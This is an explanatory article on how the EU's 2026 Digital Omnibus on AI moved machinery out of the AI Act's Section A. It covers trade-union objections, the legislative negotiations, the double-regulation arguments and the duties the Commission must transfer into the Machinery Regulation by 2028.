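# Machinery and the EU AI Act: the 2026 Digital Omnibus and worker safety

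## The two laws and the trade unions' objection

On 10 August 2026 the online magazine Social Europe published a commentary by Claes-Mikael Ståhl, Deputy General Secretary of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), and Giulio Romani, an ETUC Confederal Secretary. The commentary discusses a recent change in European Union law on artificial intelligence (AI) in machines. The EU's general law on AI, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the AI Act), sets strict requirements for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Those requirements were due to apply directly to AI that performs safety functions in machinery. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), ended this direct application when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It instead requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to write corresponding requirements into a separate law on machine safety, Regulation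 (EU) 2023/1230 (the Machinery Regulation). The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

Ståhl and Romani begin with an imagined near miss in a warehouse. An experienced forklift driver has recently trained on a truck that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes. The system fails to recognise the person, the brake never engages, and the driver stops the truck by hand with only metres to spare. Neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out afterwards what went wrong, because the truck gave no warning explaining the failure and kept no record showing whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data (the examples from which the system learned) or the AI system itself.

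Nobody is hurt in the story, and Ståhl and Romani do not present it as a real case. They use it to show that workers need to know whether the makers of such a safety system tested it properly, whether it works reliably in real conditions, whether anyone can trace and investigate its failures, and whether people can still oversee it.

### The ETUC's argument

The central complaint is that lawmakers removed one set of duties before its replacement existed. The AI Act contains binding obligations written specifically for AI, on matters such as data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management. According to Ståhl and Romani, the Machinery Regulation currently has no equivalent. The official reason for the change was to avoid duplication between the two laws, but Ståhl and Romani call this reason "ostensible" and trace the proposal to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

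Ståhl and Romani therefore describe workers' safeguards as being in limbo. The Commission has until August 2028 to act, and until it does, nobody knows exactly how each of the AI Act's requirements will reappear in the Machinery Regulation. They argue that this also hurts manufacturers, since a company designing a machine today needs to know which rules it will have to meet and how to show that it meets them. They concede that the earlier arrangement may have had faults, but they object to giving up clear rules for rules whose details do not yet exist. They ask the Commission to finish well before the deadline, publish a timetable with milestones, involve trade unions and occupational-safety experts, and show how it transfers each safeguard to the Machinery Regulation.

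In the meantime, the amending regulation lets manufacturers rely on technical standards developed for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani welcome this continuity but say that standards cannot replace law. A standard explains how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection that the legislation leaves out.

The trade unions also worry about the term "safety component". AI inside a product counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if it has a safety role and the product is of a kind that requires an outside check. The unions argue that narrowing the term further could remove obstacle detection, collision avoidance, pedestrian recognition and the forklift's brake from the high-risk class. Products with such systems could then be sold without the Act's minimum safeguards.

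The ETUC also denies that the change was needed. It argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent administrative duplication, so separating machinery from the Act created an avoidable risk. The confederation had already made this point in a statement on 8 May 2026, after negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the text. EAKL, the Estonian trade union confederation, reposted the statement as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026).

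Ståhl and Romani base these legal points on the principle that the people who design, manufacture and deploy new technology must stay responsible for the new risks it brings to work. That responsibility must not pass to the workers beside the machine, as it did in practice to the forklift driver. They expect industry to reply that AI develops too fast for legislation to keep up. They answer that lawmakers should find ways to update the law quickly, and that the speed of AI development is no reason to leave safety unregulated.

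### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and leaves minimal-risk systems largely unregulated. High-risk systems are one level below the banned practices, and companies may sell them only if they meet detailed requirements.

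An AI system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III to the Act lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, so software that sorts job applications can be high-risk. A system can also be high-risk because of its place in a regulated product, and this is the route that matters for machinery. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the AI must be a safety component of a product that falls under one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the product law must require third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an independent body before sale. The amending regulation has rewritten the Act's definition of a safety component, which now covers a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property.

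Most of the duties fall on the provider. In the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting, which in the forklift story means the employer. Seven articles contain the core requirements:

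- Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs through the AI system's whole life, with testing before sale against measures and thresholds that the provider has fixed in advance.
- Article 10 requires providers to use training, validation and testing data that meet set quality criteria.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation, complete before the system goes on sale, that demonstrates compliance.
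- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can later trace what happened.
- Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to come with instructions for use.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness against errors, and cybersecurity.

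The problems in the forklift story closely match this list. Article 12 covers the missing record, Article 14 covers the driver's ability to oversee the system, and the articles on testing, data and accuracy cover the failure to detect the colleague.

The European Commission's *Article 9* also shows how much work one of these sentences can require. A provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of normal use, estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, and revise the analysis using data from machines already on the market. It must then remove or reduce the risks by design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot remove, and inform deployers about the system, with training where appropriate. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

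Providers must also have a quality management system (Article 17), keep logs (Article 19), collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use (Article 72), and report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73). The amending regulation requires the Commission to reflect these four articles, together with the core requirements, in the Machinery Regulation.

### What the Machinery Regulation does

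The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) governs the design and construction of machinery and related products, most of which contain no AI. Its basic definition of machinery is an assembly of linked parts, put together for a specific application, with at least one moving part and a drive system powered by something other than direct human or animal effort. Forklift trucks, industrial robots and packaging lines all fit this definition. The regulation also covers lifting accessories, partly completed machinery, and safety components sold separately, including software. It replaces Directive 2006/42/EC on 20 January 2027.

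The core of the Machinery Regulation is Annex III, which lists the essential health and safety requirements that every manufacturer must meet. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the new law suits recent technology better than the directive because it addresses software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI. The ETUC's complaint is therefore narrower than it may sound. Machines with AI remain subject to a safety law, but Ståhl and Romani find no equivalent in it of the AI Act's specific duties.

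The regulation also limits what national governments can do. Under Article 4, a Member State may not keep a compliant machine off its market for reasons that the regulation covers. Article 5 lets governments set rules to protect workers who install or use machinery, but those rules may not lead to changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation. A government that considered Annex III's requirements on AI inadequate would therefore have little power to impose national design requirements. This helps explain why the ETUC puts its demands to the EU institutions.

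#### From design to CE marking

A manufacturer that wants to sell a machine in the EU first designs it to meet the requirements in Annex III and assembles technical documentation. It then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the machine meets those requirements. If the machine passes, the manufacturer draws up a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the machine. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies with EU law. No authority awards it, but national market surveillance authorities can check products later and have unsafe ones withdrawn or recalled.

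For most types of machine, the manufacturer does the assessment alone, under a procedure called internal production control. The law prescribes stricter procedures for categories with a serious inherent risk, which Annex I to the Machinery Regulation lists in two parts. (The AI Act has a separate Annex I.) Some of these procedures involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a Member State has designated for the task. In an EU type-examination, for instance, the notified body examines the design and a specimen of the machine before the manufacturer may sell others of the same type. A category belongs in Part A, which has the stricter procedures of the two parts, if it presents a serious risk and meets at least one further condition, such as uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology.

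#### Harmonised standards

Annex III states what a machine must achieve and mostly leaves open how. Harmonised standards, which European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request, fill in the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to a standard, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A manufacturer may choose another technical solution but must then prove that this solution satisfies the law.

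Ståhl and Romani's remark that standards cannot replace law rests on this division of labour, since a presumption of conformity always needs a legal requirement to refer to. The bridge in the amending regulation also has a practical weakness. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standardisation organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, the two organisations missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the others.

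#### Delegated acts

The Commission will add the AI requirements to Annex III by delegated act. The EU treaties allow Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, to give the Commission the power to amend non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The Commission consults experts, including those of the Member States, and adopts the text. Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, which can be extended by two more. If either objects, the act does not enter into force. Either can also revoke the Commission's power.

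A delegated act is in this sense the kind of quick updating mechanism that Ståhl and Romani call for. It also limits the oversight they expect from Parliament and the Council. Experts from both institutions may attend the meetings at which the Commission prepares the act, but once the Commission has adopted it, Parliament and the Council can only let it pass or block it, so they cannot add a safeguard they find missing. If they blocked a weak act late in the process, machinery could have no AI requirements at the deadline.

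### Section A and Section B

Annex I to the AI Act lists the EU product laws through which AI in a product can become high-risk. The amending regulation moved machinery from Section A of the annex to Section B. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists laws on toys, lifts and medical devices in Section A, and laws on aviation, ships' equipment, railways and vehicles in Section B, where the Machinery Regulation is now the last entry.

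Lifts are an example from Section A. Suppose a company builds a lift with an AI system that detects people in the doorway and stops the doors from closing on them. If that system is high-risk, Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act will apply to it directly, alongside the EU's law on lifts. Article 8(2), as worded in the European Commission's *Article 8*, lets providers build the testing, reporting and documentation for the AI Act into the procedures that the product law already requires. Article 9(10) allows the same for risk management, and Article 17(3) for quality management. These are the mechanisms against duplication that the ETUC cites.

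Agricultural tractors belong to Section B. If a tractor has a high-risk AI system that detects people in its path, the substantive requirements in Articles 9 to 15 apply to the manufacturer only once the EU writes them into the rules for tractors. Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly, chiefly the classification rule, a rule on testing in real-world conditions, and articles that amend other EU laws. AI in machinery has been in the same position since July 2026, except that the amending regulation gives the Commission a fixed date by which the machinery rules must apply.

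industriAll Europe, a federation of unions in manufacturing, mining and energy, objected to the move in May 2026 on just this ground. Section A, it argued, brings high-risk products under the strictest AI obligations automatically and in the same way across the EU, and Section B does not.

The lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Recital 42 of the European Union's amending regulation mentions possible overlaps between the two laws, the specific nature of the machinery sector and the need for simpler rules. It also calls for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. However, Recital 37 describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them", and cites the three mechanisms above as ways to keep the burden down. Recital 37 thus supports the ETUC's general point, so the lawmakers' case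 for treating machinery differently has to rest on something particular to that sector.

### Timeline

When machinery left Section A, the AI Act's high-risk requirements did not yet apply to any product. The original Act was to apply them to AI in products from 2 August 2027. The amending regulation postponed this to 2 August 2028 for everything that remains in Section A, because standards were late and Member States had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The machinery requirements have the same deadline. From January 2027 until the Commission's act applies, manufacturers will work under the new Machinery Regulation without the additional requirements for high-risk AI.

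| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament and the Council sign the Machinery Regulation, which the European Union publishes on 29 June. |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force. |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans begin to apply. |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI. |
| May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement that moves machinery to Section B. |
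| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council sign the amending regulation. |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force, three days after publication. |
| 10 August 2026 | Social Europe publishes Ståhl and Romani's commentary. |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces Directive 2006/42/EC. |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining AI Act procedures with those of product laws. |
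| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk requirements begin to apply to the uses in Annex III to the AI Act, such as recruitment. |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk requirements begin to apply to AI in Section A products. The Commission's delegated act for machinery must apply by the same day. |

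## How machinery came to be moved, November 2025 to July 2026

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Its draft left machinery in Section A and amended the AI Act and the EU's main aviation safety law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, but not the Machinery Regulation. Industry associations wanted machinery moved out of Section A, and the European Parliament added the move to its version of the text four months later.

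### The Commission's proposal and the first requests

The Commission tried to reduce overlap while keeping the AI Act directly applicable to products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) prints the Commission's draft beside Parliament's amendments, and two of the draft recitals show this approach. A notified body that checks products under a Section A law also needs a designation under the AI Act before it can assess the AI in those products. In recital 7, the Commission proposed a single application and a single assessment for both designations, where the product law had such a procedure. In recital 8, it sought to clarify that manufacturers could build the AI Act's quality requirements into their existing quality management system where the conformity assessment already covered that system.

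*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief published shortly before the proposal, drew on empirical research and found that companies struggled most where EU laws overlap. It concluded that the AI Act itself was "not the main obstacle", and named the Machinery Regulation as one of the difficult cases, along with the rules on medical devices and financial services. Small and medium-sized firms often found it hard to work out which rules applied to them. These findings support some kind of clarification, but they do not show that lawmakers had to take a product out of Section A to provide it.

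In February, *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), by the digital industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that since the Commission had proposed moving medical devices to Section B, it should do the same for comparable products such as machinery and radio equipment. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) asked for more. Its *Digital Fitness Check* called for the high-risk requirements on all Section A products to become part of sector law, arguing that early experience had shown the limits of general AI rules. This experience can only have come from companies' preparations, since the high-risk requirements did not yet apply to any product.

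According to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*, ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, also asked for more realistic deadlines and a clearer account of where the AI Act and machinery law overlap. Not all ten supported the later transfer. Spain, for example, signed a paper against it.

### What Parliament and the Council wanted

Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026. It deleted Section A altogether and moved every law in it to Section B. The transfer covered twelve kinds of product:

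- machinery
- toys
- recreational craft and personal watercraft
- lifts
- equipment for explosive atmospheres
- radio equipment
- pressure equipment
- cableway installations
- personal protective equipment
- appliances that burn gas
- medical devices
- in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood outside the body

Machinery appeared twice in Parliament's text, because Parliament listed both the 2006 directive and the regulation that replaces it.

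Parliament intended these products to remain subject to AI requirements, so its amendments added a nearly identical paragraph to each of the sector laws. Under the paragraph for machinery, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be deemed to constitute essential health and safety requirements" of the Machinery Regulation. The Commission could later adapt the requirements by delegated act, but for high-risk AI it could not go beyond what the AI Act required.

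This clause matters for the ETUC's complaint about a gap because, under Parliament's version, the core requirements in Articles 9 to 15 would have become part of machinery law without any further act by the Commission. Under the final regulation, the Commission must first write them in. But Parliament's clause covered only those requirements, whereas the Commission must now also reflect further duties, such as incident reporting. Parliament's text would therefore have given machine workers fewer safeguards, but with less uncertainty about whether and when they would get them.

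The Council had settled its position on 13 March and did not share Parliament's wish to abolish Section A. Cyprus, which then held the rotating Presidency and negotiated on behalf of the member states, listed the deletion in a note of 17 April as Parliament's proposal and a point still at issue (Council of the EU, 2026). The two institutions disagreed far less about timing, and both accepted the later dates for the high-risk requirements.

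Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary were among the countries opposed to Parliament's amendment, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament*. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain gave their reasons in *Simplification Without Deregulation*, a non-paper (an informal document that governments circulate during negotiations). They supported cutting unnecessary burdens but argued that a transfer to Section B would reduce protection, break up the common framework and create the legal uncertainty it was meant to remove. They also opposed broad clauses that would let a sector law override the AI Act merely because both laws pursue the same objectives.

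Parliament was divided as well. Brando Benifei, one of its leading negotiators on AI, warned that a complete transfer would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics" (Bracy, 2026, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*), a number that matches the twelve kinds of product. But Parliament's own text would have put the same AI requirements into all twelve laws. The differences would have come later, as the Commission amended each law separately and different authorities applied it. Michael McNamara, who led the work on the file for Parliament, accepted that overlapping rules can be hard to manage, but warned that regulating AI through sector laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) attributes this remark to an interview with Tech Policy Press.

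### German pressure before the April talks

The German government became the most prominent supporter of special treatment for industry. On 19 April Chancellor Friedrich Merz opened Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair, and promised to work for lighter EU rules on AI. He wanted to exempt industrial AI, where possible, from "the current regulatory straightjacket" (Rinke and Burger, Reuters, 2026, *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*). He expected AI to raise productivity and cut costs. In his speech he also argued that the people who planned the rules in Brussels years ago could not have foreseen how widely industry would use AI (heise online, *Chancellor Merz*).

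Neither of these arguments is about duplication, since a rule can hold back productivity or be out of date even if no other law contains it. According to Bracy, Merz also made the narrower point that sector law already covers many industrial products. A spokesperson for the German manufacturer Siemens made that point more sharply to Politico, calling for the reform to deliver on its promise of "stopping double regulation".

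The ZVEI, which represents Germany's electrical and digital industry, had complained about double regulation for some time and used the fair to call for a more industry-friendly AI Act. The VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, and the BDI also had a public platform at the fair. But the statements heise online quotes from their presidents are about structural reform and business costs in general, so they are poor evidence of what either association thought about moving machinery.

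Merz's governing coalition was divided. According to a Euractiv report summarised in CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*, lawmakers from the Social Democratic Party, the junior partner, wrote to German members of the European Parliament before the talks, urging them to resist changes of this kind. The government's request was also narrower than Parliament's. Markus Richter, a state secretary at the federal digital ministry, recommended moving only the industrial laws to Section B and leaving the rest in Section A, Agence Europe reported.

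The Council Presidency looked for a compromise. On 21 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) described four graduated options for how far the Council might go to meet Parliament. Two days later, Table.Media reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI. On the same day, Bertuzzi's *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* (2026) described a slightly more flexible position, with governments largely opposed to putting the AI rules into sector laws but open to changing how the Act classifies risk.

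### The failed talks of 28 April

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission met on 28 April and stopped after twelve hours without a deal, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex, cited by Bracy, reported that the talks broke down at around two in the morning over Parliament's wish to move the product laws. Casovan (2026) noted in *AI Act Omnibus* that the Commission did not support Parliament either.

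Each camp blamed the other. Arba Kokalari, a negotiator from the centre-right European People's Party, said the Council had to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy and overlapping rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told Reuters that European companies that had prepared for the rules now faced "regulatory chaos". Speaking to Euractiv, van Sparrentak accused the German members of the European People's Party of working with the far right.

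The failure put other parts of the package at risk. Without a new law, the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, would have applied from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council both wanted to postpone them, and they needed time for formal votes and publication before that date. AI in machinery already had until August 2027 under the original Act, but the dispute over products was holding up relief for companies that had nothing to do with machinery. Both institutions therefore had a strong reason to settle quickly, and a compromise confined to one product law was easier to agree in a few days than a new structure for all twelve.

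### The May deal and the final votes

The negotiators met again the following week and reached a provisional agreement after nine hours, Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported on Thursday 7 May. The Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) dates the agreement to 6 May, probably because the talks ran overnight. The member states' ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May.

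The deal moved machinery to Section B and left the other eleven kinds of product in Section A. Parliament gave up most of its demand, and the Council agreed to move one sector after refusing in April to move all twelve. Germany also received less than Richter had recommended, because industrial products such as pressure equipment stayed in Section A. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* nevertheless connects the result with the German campaign to limit the Act's reach in industry.

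For the products that stayed, negotiators chose a more limited remedy. Recital 3b of the text the ambassadors confirmed allows the Commission to limit a specific requirement of the AI Act where a Section A law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission must name the products and requirements concerned and ensure that overall protection does not fall. The IAPP article calls the measures "implementing acts", but the recital provides for delegated acts. The equivalent protection condition is stricter than the "same objectives" test that Denmark, Slovenia and Spain had opposed.

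EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the survival of Section A in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) but called the compromise's treatment of machinery a "dangerous carve-out for industrial AI". The ETUC and industriAll Europe objected in the same month. The BDI federation argued in *AI Act Omnibus* (2026) that the debate over the agreement goes beyond regulatory fine-tuning and concerns Europe's ability to turn AI into industrial applications.

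Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. It presented the result for machinery as "no overlapping rules". The vote is a poor measure of support for the machinery change, because members had to accept or reject the whole package, which also contained the postponements and a widely supported ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people.

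Machinery was a late addition to the draft law. The title of the Commission's November proposal named two laws to be amended. By 22 June, when the Council Secretariat circulated the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), the title also listed the Machinery Regulation. Belgium asked for its own statement to accompany the adoption. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June, just over a month before the old deadline.

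This history partly supports Ståhl and Romani's claim that the change came from lobbying by the machinery industry. Industry associations publicly asked for it months before the deal, and the Commission had not proposed it. But the best-documented requests came from digital and electrical companies, the BDI and the German government, so the machinery industry was at most one part of a larger campaign.

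### The case for "double regulation"

Industry mainly argued that companies have to satisfy two laws for the same product. The European Round Table for Industry's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* describes companies facing "a double or even triple layer of regulation". It says the problem is not theoretical, and its first example is machinery makers that use AI for safety functions.

Suppose a company builds an industrial robot with an AI system that stops the arm when a person comes too close. Machinery law requires the company to assess the robot's risks, including the risk that the arm strikes someone, reduce them through design and protective measures, and document this work. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires a risk management system for the AI, and the most serious risk in it would be the same collision. If the company treated the two laws separately, its engineers would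 analyse the same hazard twice, test the stop function twice and keep two sets of documents.

The AI Act already let the company avoid most of this work. Under Article 9(10), it could analyse the collision once, as part of the risk assessment for the robot, and add only what Article 9 requires beyond machinery law. Article 8(2) let it put the AI's test results and other documents into the file it already kept for the machine. The ETUC is therefore right that the Act already addressed duplicated paperwork, as Recital 37 of the amending regulation also suggests.

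Article 17(3), on quality management, would have helped machine makers less, because it applies only where sector law already requires a quality system. Some machine makers use a conformity procedure that doesn't involve one, so Article 17 would have given them extra work. That work would have come from a new safeguard that no other law required, so it would not have duplicated an existing duty.

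Public complaints about double regulation often fail to distinguish between these two kinds of cost. Removing repeated work leaves workers just as safe, but removing an additional duty may not. The Commission has to reintroduce the AI Act's requirements through machinery law, so companies should save the cost of repeated work but still bear the cost of meeting the requirements. Companies that supported the move because they wanted fewer requirements, in the spirit of Merz's speech, will have a reason to press for a weak delegated act.

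#### What merged procedures could not solve

Even with the provisions on merging, industry can reasonably argue that a shared file does not settle how the two laws fit together. The robot maker would still need to know whether a test that satisfies the machinery rules also satisfies Article 15 of the AI Act on accuracy, and two authorities could give different answers. The lawmakers recognised this danger and used Recital 3a of the text that the ambassadors confirmed to ask the Commission and national authorities to prevent overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement. Small firms had a similar problem finding out which rules apply to them, and a single law for machines could make this easier.

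There was also no practical experience to show how well merging would work, because no machine maker had yet used the relevant provisions under real conditions. Supporters of Section A were relying on them, and critics were predicting that they would fail.

However, moving machinery means that the same AI can fall under different rules in different products. A supplier might sell one AI system for detecting people to both robot makers and lift manufacturers. Before the change, both groups would have worked from the same AI requirements. Now the requirements for lifts come from the AI Act, and those for robots will come from the Commission's delegated act. If the wording differs, the supplier may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same software. A similar problem can arise within a single machine if it has a wireless connection, because the law on radio equipment, which DIGITALEUROPE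 had also wanted to move, stayed in Section A.

This was the practical side of Benifei's warning and of industriAll Europe's argument that Section A applies the same obligations across the EU. Casovan reported that Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standardisation work on AI, hoped lawmakers would leave the structure of the high-risk rules alone, because changing it would invalidate some of the foundations of several years' work. Laura Caroli, a former adviser to Benifei who had helped negotiate the AI Act, also feared damage to the standards system. Much of the standards work should remain usable if the Commission keeps its machinery requirements close to the AI Act's, but machine makers could face another wait for standards if it doesn't.

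The remedy in Recital 3b is perhaps the strongest evidence that lawmakers had an alternative. They could have kept machinery in Section A and let the Commission switch off individual requirements that the Machinery Regulation already matched. This would have removed only the duplication, and the AI-specific duties that Ståhl and Romani find missing from machinery law would have stayed in force until an equivalent existed. It would also have been slower for machine makers, who would have had to wait for the Commission to examine each requirement, but they now have to wait for the Commission anyway.

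### What is known about the costs

The most prominent cost figure in the debate came from Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the director general of DIGITALEUROPE, who told the IAPP after the April talks failed that a better agreement could avoid "up to 31 billion euros in unnecessary compliance costs". Her statement includes no calculation, does not separate machinery from other sectors, and does not specify which costs are unnecessary, which is the central question in the dispute. The ERT statement cites an estimate of around €500 billion a year, but this covers regulatory compliance across the entire EU economy and is not specific to AI.

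Neither figure measures what machine makers gain from the move to Section B. A useful estimate would compare the cost of compliance for a specific machine, such as the robot with the AI stop function, under two separate procedures, one merged procedure under Articles 8(2) and 9(10), and the future machinery rules. Comparing the separate procedures with the merged one would show how much duplication the AI Act could already remove. The move itself would save the difference between the merged procedure and the future rules, which nobody can calculate until the Commission has written those rules.

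## What the amending regulation removes and what must replace it

The EU's amending regulation already sets much of what the new machinery rules must contain, but nobody can estimate their cost until the Commission writes them. Article 1 of the regulation amends the AI Act, Article 2 aviation law, and Article 3 the Machinery Regulation.

### Which parts of the AI Act still apply

Article 1 deletes point 1 of Section A, which named the 2006 machinery directive, and adds the Machinery Regulation as point 21 of Section B. Until January 2027 the directive still governs new machines but appears in neither section. This omission has no practical effect, because the AI Act's classification rule for AI in products does not apply until 2 August 2028.

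The move also shows in a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body may assess. The codes for product laws run from AIP 0102 to AIP 0112, one for each of the eleven laws still in Section A. Machinery has no code, so a notified body cannot be designated under the AI Act to assess AI in machines.

The new Article 2(2) leaves only these provisions directly applicable to high-risk AI in a machine:

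- Article 6(1) determines whether the AI is high-risk.
- Article 60a lets Member States permit tests in real-world conditions.
- Articles 102 to 110 amend nine other EU laws, none of them on machinery.
- Article 111 deals with AI systems already on the market when the Act's requirements start, and Article 112 with the Commission's reviews of the Act.

Article 60a gives machine makers less freedom to test AI in real conditions than Section A companies have. A lift manufacturer, for example, can rely directly on Article 60 of the AI Act to test a high-risk system this way before selling it. A robot manufacturer can use Article 60a only where a Member State has chosen to allow such tests, adopted a framework for them and notified the Commission. The manufacturer must then agree a testing plan with the national authority. The test is meant to check the AI against Articles 8 to 15, so those articles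 already serve as a benchmark for machines that no law yet requires to meet them.

Articles 57 to 59 govern regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests AI under an authority's supervision before selling it. Every Member State must have one running by 2 August 2027. For Section B products, these articles apply only once sector law has integrated the high-risk requirements. If the Commission's act arrives in the summer of 2028, lift manufacturers could use the sandboxes for a year before robot manufacturers can do so on the same terms, which gives machine makers their own reason to want an early act.

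Article 2(2) covers only AI that is high-risk through Article 6(1). A system that monitors workers or allocates tasks can still be high-risk through Annex III to the AI Act after the move. This partly answers AlgorithmWatch's concern in *The AI Omnibus* that AI in machinery also affects work pace, monitoring and workers' ability to challenge decisions, and that machinery law does not cover all of these risks.

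The law is less clear when one system both performs a safety function and monitors workers. For example, a camera system might stop a robot when someone comes close and also record how fast each worker moves. For Section A products, the amending regulation settles which conformity procedure such a system must follow. It has no similar rule for Section B. Read literally, "only" in Article 2(2) could mean that the camera's safety function takes its monitoring function out of the AI Act as well. A court might well reject this reading, since it would let manufacturers avoid the Act's rules on monitoring by combining the two functions.

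### The Commission's mandate

Article 3 adds two paragraphs to Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation. Under the first, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" that add health and safety requirements to Annex III for AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The additions must reflect "the relevant requirements" of Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15) and of its Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. The second paragraph requires the Commission to take the AI Act's objectives into account, to ensure "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act, and to have the delegated acts apply by 2 August 2028.

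The word "shall" means that the Commission must act. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an overview from a company that sells software for CE marking, gives 2 August 2028 as the latest date for publishing the acts. The regulation is stricter, because the acts must apply by that date.

The Commission holds this power for five years from 27 July 2026, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can therefore amend Annex III again if its first set of requirements proves inadequate. Because the power is for "adding" requirements, the Commission would find it harder to justify using it later to cut them.

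The move may extend protection in Northern Ireland. The Machinery Regulation applies there under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit trade arrangement, so the delegated act will apply directly. The EU believes the AI Act should apply there too, but the UK has not yet decided, according to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). If machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI requirements might never have applied to machines sold in Northern Ireland.

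### Which duties carry over

The table sorts the AI Act's main duties by what happens to them after the move. "Matched" means the Machinery Regulation has a comparable duty, though the wording may differ.

| AI Act | Duty | Outcome for machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 | Meet the core requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity | Named in the mandate |
| Article 17 | Run a quality management system | Named in the mandate |
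| Article 19 | Keep the system's automatic logs | Named in the mandate |
| Article 72 | Monitor the system's performance after sale | Named in the mandate |
| Article 73 | Report serious incidents | Named in the mandate |
| Article 18 | Keep documentation for ten years | Not named, matched |
| Article 20 | Correct or withdraw non-compliant products and inform authorities of risks | Not named, matched |
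| Article 21 | Cooperate with authorities | Not named, matched |
| Articles 22 to 24 | Duties of authorised representatives, importers and distributors | Not named, matched |
| Article 25(1) | Take over the provider's duties after substantially modifying a system | Not named, matched |
| Articles 43, 47 and 48 | Conformity assessment, declaration of conformity and CE marking | Not named, matched except for the check on quality management |
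| Article 25(2) and (4) | Share information and technical access along the supply chain | Not named, unmatched |
| Article 26 | Duties of deployers, such as employers | Not named, unmatched |
| Article 4 | Support AI literacy among staff | Not named, unmatched |
| Article 27 | Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Not named, unmatched; would not have applied to machinery anyway |
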